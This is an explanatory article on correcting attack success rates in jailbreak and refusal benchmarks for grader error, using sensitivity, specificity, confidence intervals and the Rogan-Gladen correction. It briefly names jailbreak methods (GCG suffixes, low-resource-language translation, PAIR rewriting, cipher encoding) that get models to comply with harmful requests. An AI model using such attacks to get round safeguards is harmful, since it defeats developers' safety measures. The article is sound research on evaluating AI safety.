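# Correcting jailbreak and safety benchmark results for grader error

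## What does a published attack success rate count, and how can the grader distort it?

A jailbreak is an attack, usually a specially written prompt, that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware or a fake news story. Researchers test jailbreaks, and models' resistance to them, by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of requests, counted as producing a harmful response. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and found an ASR in 66 of them.

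One benchmark run can produce thousands of responses, more than most teams can read, so a program called the grader usually judges them. The grader may be a classifier trained to spot harmful text, a general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict, or a simple search for refusal phrases like "I'm sorry". Of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human annotators, often in combination.

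When a grader judges the responses, the published percentage is a raw rate, the share of responses the grader labelled positive (harmful, or a successful attack). Readers usually want the true rate, the share that would be positive if every response had a reference label. Reference labels come from people, typically by majority vote among several. The raw rate and the true rate can differ by a lot, and readers can't tell how much from the published percentage alone.

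### From one request to a percentage

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pipeline typical of these benchmarks. It starts with a list of 510 harmful behaviours. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the target model answers each prompt, and a classifier labels each answer 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these labels.

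Graders can disagree about whether the same response is a successful attack. Wan and colleagues used all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely reused list, to attack two of Meta's Llama models with GCG, a method that searches by computer for a string of characters to append to the request. One request asked for fake news, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI's Moderation service both flagged the story for violence. The HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4o grader whose prompt listed criteria for harm both treated it as parody. The guideline for the human labels also supports treating the story as parody, because it required fake news to be capable of plausibly causing harm and excluded obvious jokes. Depending on the grader, this response adds either 1/520 (about 0.2 percentage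 points) or nothing to the model's ASR.

Some of that disagreement comes from different definitions of success rather than from error. Mazeika and colleagues count a non-working keylogger script as a success because the model visibly tried to write one, while a team worried about real-world damage might not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that one cannot talk about a grader's accuracy until somebody has written down the criterion it is supposed to apply. The reference label then stands in for that criterion, and a grader makes an error when its verdict differs from the label. Human labellers make errors too, but the usual measures treat their labels as the truth.

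Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, an ASR is generally the fraction of goals met rather than the fraction of attacks that worked. If an attack gets fifty tries at each request, one positive label among the fifty is often enough to count the request as a success, so the grader has fifty chances to produce a false positive. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with errors independent of each other. After fifty harmless responses per request, it would count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks, even though none succeeded.

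Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap in their own experiments. One family of attacks translates the request into languages that models have seen little text in, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back. Phrase matching scored it as successful on 144 of 150 combinations of request and model (96.0%), while a language model following a written scoring guide scored it as successful on 4 of 150 (2.7%). When they read 50 final responses from one of the target models, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help with the request either. They did not have reference labels for every response, so they could not determine how much of the 93-point gap was grader error, or which grader made the errors.

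### The two-by-two table

Measuring grader error requires a set of responses that each have both a grader label and a reference label. The two labels place each response in one of four cells. As an invented example, suppose people judged 200 of 1,000 such responses harmful.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: positive | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Grader: negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
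| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The raw rate is 260 out of 1,000, or 26%. The 80 harmless responses that the grader flagged are false positives, and the 20 harmful ones that it let through are false negatives. All the common measures of a grader come out of these cells:

- Sensitivity, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader labels positive: 180/200, or 90%.
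- Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that the grader labels negative: 720/800, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is one minus specificity: 80/800, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of the grader's positives that are truly harmful: 180/260, or about 69%.
- Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all responses on which the two labels match: 900/1,000, or 90%.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.8 here. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has a J of 0, and its labels carry no information.

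Sensitivity is calculated only from the harmful column and specificity only from the harmless one, so neither changes merely because a model produces more or less harm, but precision does. If the same grader, still with 90% sensitivity and specificity, scores 1,000 responses from a more robust model, only 50 of them harmful, it will flag about 45 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Precision falls from 69% to 32%, and the raw rate is 14% against a true rate of 5%.

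Agreement is one of the least useful measures for judging a rate, because it does not show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. In the table, 90% agreement means 100 errors. With 200 harmful responses, the raw rate is 30% if all the errors are false positives, 10% if they are all false negatives, and exactly 20%, the true rate, if they are split evenly and cancel. The raw rate differs from the true rate by false positives *minus* false negatives, divided by the number of responses, whereas disagreement is false positives *plus* false negatives, divided by the same number. Agreement of 90% therefore guarantees only that the raw rate on those responses is within 10 points of the true rate, which is a wide margin when the true rate is 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example with a true rate of 50% and accuracy of 80%, where one mix of errors leads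 to an expected ASR of 60% and another to 46%.

Real graders behave like this. Wan and colleagues had one annotator label all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack. The annotator marked 48 as successes, so the true rate by those labels is 4.6%. They also published the number of misses and false alarms for each grader, and the other columns are calculated from those counts.

| Grader | False negatives | False positives | Sensitivity | Agreement | Raw rate |
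|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 97.8% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 96.9% | 4.6% |
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 96.7% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 92.3% | 5.6% |

The top four graders are within about one point of each other on agreement, but their raw attack success rates (ASRs) differ by a factor of two. The GPT-4o grader gets the ASR exactly right even though it misses a third of the successful attacks, which is why Nguyen and colleagues warn that a matching ASR does not prove a grader correct on individual responses. Of the five graders, Llama Guard 3 is the best at identifying successful attacks and OpenAI Moderation is by far the worst. Yet OpenAI Moderation's raw ASR is closer to the true rate because its many false positives and false negatives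 mostly offset each other. They may not do so with a different model or attack.

When successful attacks are rare, a grader can also agree closely with the annotator without detecting any of them. Labelling all 1,040 of these responses harmless would give 95.4% agreement, because the annotator counted only 48 as successes. Wan and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier that came close to doing this, then dropped it from the comparison. It flagged 3 responses, none of them successes, so its sensitivity was zero, but its agreement was 95.1%, higher than OpenAI Moderation's.

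### Bias and sampling error

Even with perfect reference labels on every response, an ASR would still carry some uncertainty, because a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different percentage. This sampling error scatters results on both sides of the right answer and shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Bias, by contrast, makes results scatter around the wrong answer.

Grader error produces bias in a predictable way. On average, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it out,

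raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first product counts the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With the invented grader this gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, the 26% in the table. (Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can also run the equation backwards, from the raw rate to the true one.)

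The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate. For a model that never produces a harmful response, the invented grader would still report 10%. At a true rate of 50%, its errors cancel on average. At 80%, it reports 74%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. They study graders that mark answers correct or incorrect, but the same algebra applies to harmful and harmless. The crossover is at the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate (one minus sensitivity). For a grader with a false positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 10%, the crossover is at 75%, so the grader overstates every true rate below that. In safety benchmarks, false positives therefore matter most for the models that resist attacks best, because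 nearly all of their responses are harmless and could be wrongly marked harmful.

When benchmarks report error bars, these account for sampling error. For evaluations scored 0 or 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the standard method, which calculates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of independent questions. The 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a raw rate of 26% on 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 23.3% to 28.7%.

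This interval accounts for sampling error but not for the grader's bias. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If one repeatedly drew 1,000 fresh prompts and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the share of responses in the whole pool that *this grader* would label positive. With the invented grader that share is 26%, and the true rate of 20% is outside the interval. Grading 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 narrows the interval to between 25.1% and 26.9%, which reduces the sampling error by a factor of about three but leaves the bias at six points.

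Apart from grader error, the validity of the ordinary interval depends on whether the questions are independent and which quantity it estimates. When questions come in related groups, Miller found, the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. Several attacks built on the same request form such a group. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple interval is valid for the wider universe but too wide for the fixed set. Grader error affects both estimates in the same way, because the grader mislabels responses regardless of which quantity is being estimated.

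For proportions near zero, which are common when models are robust, statisticians usually prefer the Wilson interval, a variant that keeps a nonzero width when there are no positives. Wan and colleagues use it, but it also treats every label as correct. Treating their 1,040 pooled responses as independent gives a Wilson interval of 2.3% to 4.4% for the HarmBench classifier's 33 positives and 5.2% to 8.2% for the 68 positives from phrase matching. The intervals do not overlap, even though both graders labeled the same responses, and the annotator's rate of 4.6% falls between them.

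## What do benchmarks report about their graders, and what reaches the main result?

Four jailbreak and refusal benchmarks published in 2024 tested their graders against human labels and reported some measure of the graders' performance. None of the four papers uses that measure to adjust its results or gives intervals for the rates in its main results table.

HarmBench is one of the four benchmarks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers 100 harmful requests and a public leaderboard of attacks and defences. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics. It reports a fulfilment rate, the share of responses with substantial content that helps with the request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores each response from 0 to 1 for how much it would help the attacker,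 and averages the scores over 313 requests.

The models in these papers, such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but at least two of the benchmarks are still in use. Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran their experiments on a subset of JailbreakBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark and describes its classifier's agreement levels as "comparable to GPT-4". A reader of that description learns that the grader is good, but not how often it is wrong or in which direction.

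The table compares the four benchmarks with the 2026 experiment in which Wan and colleagues had one annotator label every response. None of the main results in the table are corrected for grader error.

| Benchmark or experiment | Human-labelled responses | Published measure of the grader | Main result | Interval on the main result | Can a reader recover sensitivity and specificity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
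| HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues | About 600 | 93.2% agreement | ASR, to one decimal | None | Not from agreement |
| JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues | 300 | 90.7% agreement, 11.6% false positive rate, 5.5% miss rate | ASR, in whole percentages | None | Yes |
| SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues | 7,040, of which 4,400 for testing | Kappa of 81.0%; recall for each label in an appendix | Fulfilment rate, to the nearest percentage point | None | Yes, from the appendix |
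| StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues | 1,361 | Bias of 0.012 ± 0.01, mean absolute error of 0.077 ± 0.01, rank correlation of 0.846 | Mean score from 0 to 1 | None; a general figure for prompt sampling appears under limitations | No, because the scores are graded |
| GCG experiment, Wan and colleagues | 1,040 | Counts of false positives and false negatives | ASR | Wilson, from grader labels | Yes |

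### Who labelled what

To measure both kinds of error, a team needs many harmful and many harmless responses. An ordinary benchmark run may not supply enough of both, so each of the four teams designed its labelled set to include enough of each.

- Mazeika and colleagues picked responses in pairs, one that their classifier had marked positive and one that it had marked negative.
- Chao and colleagues took 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and added 100 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.
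- Souly and colleagues found that few attacks worked on their first three target models, so they added Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained its refusals away.
- Xie and colleagues collected 16 responses to each request, eight to the plain wording and eight to versions that they had reworded, translated or encoded. About 30% of the responses were fulfilments.

The number of people who decided each reference label also varies. Three experts labelled the JailbreakBench responses, agreed about 95% of the time, and settled the rest by majority. For StrongREJECT, five hired labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 until the $2,500 budget ran out, and the median became the reference label. Six authors divided the SORRY-Bench responses between them, so a typical response has one person's label. All six also labelled the same 100 responses as a check, and agreed closely. Mazeika and colleagues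 used majority labels, but their paragraph on the labelled set gives no figure for agreement and ends at the words "Inter-annotator agreement".

A grader's score on a labelled set can overstate its accuracy if its developers also used that set to improve it. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4's grading prompts until they did well on the human labels, then used GPT-4 to train their own classifier over 15 rounds, tracking its accuracy on the same labels as it rose. The 93.2% agreement is therefore not a clean test on unseen data. Xie and colleagues kept their 2,640 training labels separate from their 4,400 test labels, although both sets contain responses to the same 440 requests. This is a reasonable test for SORRY-Bench itself, since every model on the leaderboard answers those requests, but it would be a poor guide to the grader's accuracy on requests from outside the benchmark.

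### What a reader can work out from the published statistic

For HarmBench the published measure is agreement: 94.5% on standard requests, 90.5% on requests that come with a passage of context, and 93.2% overall. The percentages fit 402 and 200 responses with 22 and 19 errors, and Mazeika and colleagues do mention a total of 41 errors. (For a second classifier, meant for developing attacks, they give 88.6% agreement and 51 errors. Those two figures don't fit together, because 51 errors in 602 responses would be 91.5% agreement.)

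The agreement figure doesn't show how many of the 41 errors were false positives. As an example, HarmBench records a 34.5% ASR for the GCG attack on Llama 2 7B with standard requests. For illustration, we can assume that the grader marked 201 of the 402 labelled responses positive and 201 negative.

- If all 22 errors were false positives, 10.9% of the grader's positives were wrong, and the true rate would be 34.5% × 0.891, or about 31%.
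- If all 22 were false negatives, 10.9% of the grader's negatives were really harmful, and the true rate would be 34.5% + 65.5% × 0.109, or about 42%.

Even if the grader errs as often on GCG responses as it did on the labelled set, the published agreement is consistent with either figure and any value between them.

Even with the split, a reader could not calculate sensitivity and specificity directly. The classifier's verdicts determined which responses people labelled, so the labels give the share of its positives that are harmful (precision) and the share of its negatives that are harmless. Calculating sensitivity also requires the raw rate among all the responses from which the sample came.

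The main text of SORRY-Bench gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often the grader and the human each choose each label. Kappa is less misleading than plain agreement when one label dominates. A grader that called everything harmless would have a kappa of 0, however rare harm was. But kappa counts false positives and false negatives alike as disagreements, so it doesn't show the direction of the bias either.

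For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues trained several graders on their human labels. The graders built on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have almost identical kappas. In an appendix, they also report "fulfillment recall" and "refusal recall", which are sensitivity and specificity.

| Fine-tuned grader | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected raw rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
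| Mistral 7B (the one SORRY-Bench uses) | 81.0% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8% | 83.9% | 95.6% | 28% |

The last column comes from putting the two error rates into the equation for the raw rate. The Mistral grader would make a model that fulfils 30% of requests appear four points worse than it is, and the Llama grader would make it appear nearly two points better. The main text gives readers no reason to prefer one grader or to expect their results to differ.

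JailbreakBench is the easiest of the four to work with because Chao and colleagues report both the false positive rate and the miss rate for six graders. Readers can reconstruct the counts from these rates, which for all six graders fit a labelled set of 110 harmful and 190 harmless responses. On that set, the chosen grader, Meta's Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, missed 6 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 22 harmless ones. Counts are more useful than percentages because they let readers calculate the uncertainty in each error rate. For 22 false positives in 190 harmless responses, a 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 17%.

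The 190 harmless responses mix failed attacks with responses to harmless requests from XSTest. If all 100 XSTest examples count as harmless, they make up more than half of the 190, but the benchmark's attack table contains no harmless requests. Chao and colleagues trace much of the HarmBench classifier's 26.8% false positive rate to the XSTest examples. Correcting an ASR requires the false positive rate on failed attacks alone. The published table doesn't give that rate separately, but readers can calculate it from the labelled responses, which Chao and colleagues have released.

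StrongREJECT's grader produces a score rather than a yes or no, so the natural measure of its error is bias, the average of the grader's score minus the human score. Souly and colleagues report a bias of 0.012, with a 95% interval of ± 0.01, for the version of the grader they use in their results. StrongREJECT is the only one of the four papers that gives intervals for any of its grader statistics.

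The bias of 0.012 is negligible on the labelled set as a whole because two larger errors nearly cancel. Souly and colleagues also report that the grader gave an average of 0.039 to responses that people scored as 0. Their figures for mean absolute error (0.077 over all responses, 0.196 over those with a human score above 0) imply that about three quarters of the labelled responses had a human score of 0. To produce an overall bias of 0.012, the grader must have scored the remaining quarter roughly 0.07 too low. The near-zero bias therefore depends on the mix of responses. With the same errors, a model that gave only useless answers would score about 0.04 too high, and one that gave only harmful answers would score about 0.07 too low.

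### What the results tables print

All four papers use human labels to choose or justify a grader, but not to calculate the results. Chao and colleagues used theirs to compare six graders. They chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4, which was about as accurate, because anyone can download Llama and rerun the evaluation. In the StrongREJECT paper, Souly and colleagues compared nine graders and found that phrase matching overstated the human score by 0.484 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Choosing a better grader this way removes a lot of error, but the remaining error goes into the results uncorrected.

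The HarmBench tables give ASRs to a tenth of a percentage point. Under one attack, for example, the ASR is 2.7% for Claude 2 and 2.6% for Claude 2.1. The overall figures also combine results from two graders. A quarter of the 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, and Mazeika and colleagues grade these with a program that compares the response with the original text. A language-model classifier grades the rest, and the 93.2% agreement applies only to that classifier.

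JailbreakBench reports attack success "according to Llama-3-70B as a judge", which makes clear which grader produced the verdicts. Chao and colleagues write that this grader's relatively low false positive rate may systematically reduce success rates, and they welcome this as conservative. The grader is conservative compared with one that has more false positives, but mostly not compared with the human labels. Its false positive rate is 11.6% and its miss rate is 5.5%, so on average it would overstate any true success rate below about 68%, the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For the SORRY-Bench grader, that point is about 57%. Only 8 of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested have raw fulfilment rates above one half, so if the published error rates apply, the leaderboard makes nearly all the others look less safe than they are.

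Both papers contain evidence that their graders' reported false positive rates don't apply everywhere. If the JailbreakBench grader flagged 11.6% of all harmless responses, we would expect no attack to score much below 12%, even against a model that never complied. Yet 4 of the 16 results in the main attack table are 0%, and two more are 3% and 4%. Similarly, when SORRY-Bench encoded its requests with Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, the fulfilment rate fell to about zero for all eight models tested. An 8.9% false positive rate would have produced around 39 false alarms per model.

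The likely explanation is that graders rarely mistake a flat refusal or nonsense for help, but do mistake harmless responses that look like help. Xie and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a website promoting anorexia and bulimia and instead listed ordinary advice on healthy eating and exercise. The human label was refusal, but the grader labelled the response fulfilment, and Xie and colleagues suspect the list format was the cause. They also found errors in the other direction. In one case, a model wrote the requested tweet calling climate change a hoax but added a disclaimer, and the grader labelled the response a refusal. A model's raw rate will therefore depend partly on how it responds when it doesn't help. Two equally safe models could score differently because one refuses in a sentence and the other changes the subject at length.

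The published error rates show that grader error is large compared with many of the differences in the tables, but they do not justify subtracting a fixed number of points from every row.

### What the error margins cover

Monteuuis and colleagues write that most published papers on attacks report the ASR as a point estimate, but they don't give a count. The claim that benchmarks *usually* leave grader error out rests on individual cases like these until somebody tallies how many evaluations validate their grader, print an interval or correct the rate.

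Some of these papers discuss uncertainty outside their main tables. Souly and colleagues calculate in their limitations section that 313 requests are enough to estimate a mean score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence. The calculation is 1.64 × √(0.25/313), where 0.25 is the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have. Because it uses only the number of requests from the experiment, the result would be the same for a perfect grader and for phrase matching.

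Xie and colleagues ran 26 of their models three times, because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer differently each time. They report the standard deviation of the fulfilment rate and found that this randomness generally had a negligible effect. Chao and colleagues report that running some models through a hosting company rather than on their own machines changed the ASR by 1 to 3 points at most. Both checks test whether the measurement is repeatable. They would not reveal a grader that misreads the same kind of response in every run, because the results would still agree.

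Graders can also give different verdicts on the same response. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and a grader set above zero may judge a response harmful once and harmless the next time. Monteuuis and colleagues measured the effect by counting an attack as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were positive, instead of one. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations of attack, model and grader they tried. With the grader's temperature at zero, the ASR didn't fall, because each response got the same verdict every time.

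That second result does not show that the grader is accurate. A grader at temperature zero that mistakes healthy-eating tips for eating-disorder propaganda will make the same mistake all ten times. Requiring ten positive verdicts changes what counts as a success. It may well remove some false positives, but it can also discard harmful responses that the grader judges inconsistently. Without human labels, there is no way to know how many of each it removes. The size of the test also matters. Monteuuis and colleagues partly attribute the largest differences between repeated runs of an attack to an evaluation set of 10 prompts, on which one changed verdict moves the ASR by 10 points.

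A more careful paper puts a Wilson interval around each ASR, as Wan and colleagues do. For an observed proportion p among n responses, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula needs only p and n, so the grader's error rates have no way in.

These intervals, calculated here from the JailbreakBench results for GPT-4, show how the main table would look in this form. Each attack covers 100 requests.

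| Attack on GPT-4 | Published ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for a suffix, with a hand-tuned template | 78% | 69% to 85% |
| PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request | 34% | 25% to 44% |
| GCG suffixes found on another model | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| A popular hand-written template | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Confidence intervals would be more informative than bare percentages. They show, for example, that 100 requests are too few to distinguish an ASR of 34% from one of 40%, and that a measured ASR of 0% is compatible with a true rate of a few percent.

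Such an interval can still mislead near the bottom of a leaderboard, as in SORRY-Bench. Xie and colleagues report a fulfilment rate of 7% for Gemini 1.5, one of the lowest of any model. On 440 requests, the Wilson interval is about 5% to 10%. This excludes zero, but a model that refused everything would have an expected raw rate of 8.9%, which is inside the interval, if the grader's published false positive rate held for its responses.

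## How is a reported rate corrected for grader error?

A benchmark that relies on an imperfect grader has the same problem as a health survey that relies on an imperfect medical test. Epidemiologists have long used the test's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true rate from the raw one. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and derived the adjustment now called the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models that grade other models. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also treat such grading as a classical measurement-error problem and start from the same equation.

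### Deriving the correction

The starting point is the equation for the raw rate:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true rate.

The false positive rate is one minus specificity, so the new bracket equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is Youden's J. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives the correction:

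true rate = (raw rate − false positive rate) / J = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / J.

For the invented grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a raw rate of 26% becomes (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 20%, which is the true rate.

The corrected rate can also be pictured as the raw rate's position on a scale. A model that never produced harm would have a raw rate equal to the grader's false positive rate, and one that always did would have a raw rate equal to the grader's sensitivity. J is the distance between these two ends. The invented grader's scale runs from 10% to 90%, so a raw rate of 26% is a fifth of the way along it, which gives a corrected rate of 20%.

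*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study implied that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. When a condition is rare, a test that wrongly flags only 3% of the people without it can more than double the apparent rate.

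The formula fails when J is zero, because the grader's labels then carry no information. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if its sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate, which means J must be above zero.

### The HarmBench classifier

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the HarmBench classifier's false positives from its false negatives. Gao ran the classifier on 596 human-labelled responses from the HarmBench validation set and measured a precision of 0.835 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.974.

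Readers can derive the four cells of the two-by-two table, which Gao doesn't print. For three other graders, the paper gives the recall and the number of true positives, such as 175 true positives at a recall of 0.648. Dividing the true positives by the recall gives about 270 harmful responses each time. The classifier's recall of 0.974 means that it caught about 263 of them (0.974 × 270) and missed 7. Its precision of 0.835 means that it flagged about 315 responses (263 / 0.835), so 52 were false positives.

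| Derived counts | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: positive | 263 | 52 | 315 |
| Grader: negative | 7 | 274 | 281 |
| Total | 270 | 326 | 596 |

These counts give an accuracy of 537/596, or 90.1%, the same as Gao's published figure. Gao's rerun has 59 errors, compared with the 41 that Mazeika and colleagues reported on a set of nearly the same size. Gao used a compressed version of the classifier, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's stored ones on 98.7% of the responses. Compression can therefore explain at most about 8 of the 18 extra errors.

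Of the 59 errors, 52 are false positives. The false positive rate is 52/326, or 16.0%, and J is 0.974 − 0.160, or about 0.815. Some raw ASRs then convert as follows:

- A raw ASR of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.160) / 0.815, or about 17%.
- A raw ASR of 95% becomes (0.95 − 0.160) / 0.815, or about 97%.
- A raw ASR of 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.160) / 0.815, or about −7%.

In the 30% case, about 172 of 1,000 responses would be harmful, and the classifier would flag 168 of them. It would also flag about 132 of the 828 harmless ones, so about 44% of the 300 apparent successes would be false.

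The correction raises the 95% and lowers the 30% because the classifier's false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 86%. Grader error moves other rates towards this balance point, and the correction reverses that by multiplying their distance from it by 1/J. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader decided whether comments from two peer reviewers made the same criticism. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so its errors cancel out at about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw rate of around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human had raw rates of 5% to 8%, and the same formula cuts a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

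The 17% for the HarmBench classifier is a central estimate, and its interval must account for uncertainty in the raw rate and both error rates. The 16.0% false positive rate may also be higher than it would be in an ordinary benchmark run, because Mazeika and colleagues chose about equal numbers of classifier positives and negatives for labelling.

### What a negative result means

A share of responses can't be negative, so a corrected rate of −7% means that the raw rate and the error rates are inconsistent. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for a valid answer. Sensitivity must exceed the false positive rate, and the raw rate must be between the two. With the derived HarmBench counts, valid raw rates run from 16.0% to 97.4%. A raw ASR of 10% is below this range, and a raw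 ASR of 100% is above it and would be corrected to 103%.

Chance can push a raw rate slightly below the grader's false positive rate. If a grader with a 16% false positive rate scored 400 harmless responses, it would flag about 64 on average, and between about 50 and 78 in 95% of such runs. A raw rate of 10% is only 40 positives, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so the grader probably flags less than 16% of the harmless responses in that run.

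HarmBench's own results contain a mismatch of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks and report an ASR of 5.9% for it under the GCG attack. The classifier grades three quarters of the text requests, and a separate program grades the copyright requests. At the 16% false positive rate measured on the labelled set, the classifier alone would have produced an ASR of about 12% even if no responses were harmful. Its false positive rate must therefore be lower on this model's responses than on the labelled set.

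Even when the correction gives a negative result, the raw rate still limits how high the true rate can be. As long as the grader is better than chance, its false positive rate can't be much above the raw rate, so a raw ASR of 10% implies a false positive rate of about 10% or less on those responses. If sensitivity is still 97.4%, the true rate is between zero, if the false positive rate is 10%, and about 10%, if the false positive rate is zero. Narrowing that range requires human labels from that run.

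Flor and colleagues note that analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. On a safety leaderboard this would be misleading, because the 0% would look like a perfect score when it means that the error rates used were wrong for that model. Edwards and colleagues advise analysts who try a range of plausible error rates to discard any combination that the observed rate rules out.

A zero can also come from a grader that misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated quality check on a food-ordering agent. In one batch the check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so its sensitivity on that batch was zero and its clean report was worthless. Correcting the raw rate of zero would not help, because the result is zero or less whatever the specificity is. If a grader were known to catch 97% of harmful responses, several hundred responses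 with none flagged would be good evidence that harm was rare.

### Why multiplying by precision goes wrong

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 30% into about 25% (0.30 × 0.835) rather than 17%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the same correction, with human labels only for responses that a grader had flagged, so its corrected rates exclude any harm the grader missed.

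The shortcut is appealing because multiplying by precision should remove the false positives. It does so correctly if the precision comes from the responses being corrected. Here it comes from a labelled set in which 45% of responses were harmful, and precision depends on that share. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, which in the terms used here is

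precision = sensitivity × true rate / (sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

At a true rate of 45%, the formula gives the HarmBench classifier a precision of about 83.5%, which matches its measured precision. At a true rate of 17%, precision falls to 56%. Multiplying the reported rate of 30% by 56% gives 16.8%, which is 0.4 points below the corrected rate of 17.2%. The difference is the harmful responses that the grader missed.

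Precision can fall even when a grader makes both false positives and false negatives less often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six jailbreak graders on two human-labelled sets. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, performed best on both sets. The counts below are calculated from Mu's accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and false positive rates.

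| JADES, derived from Mu's figures | JailbreakQR | JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 330 |
| Share harmful | about 53% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | about 90% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Precision | about 95% | 87% |

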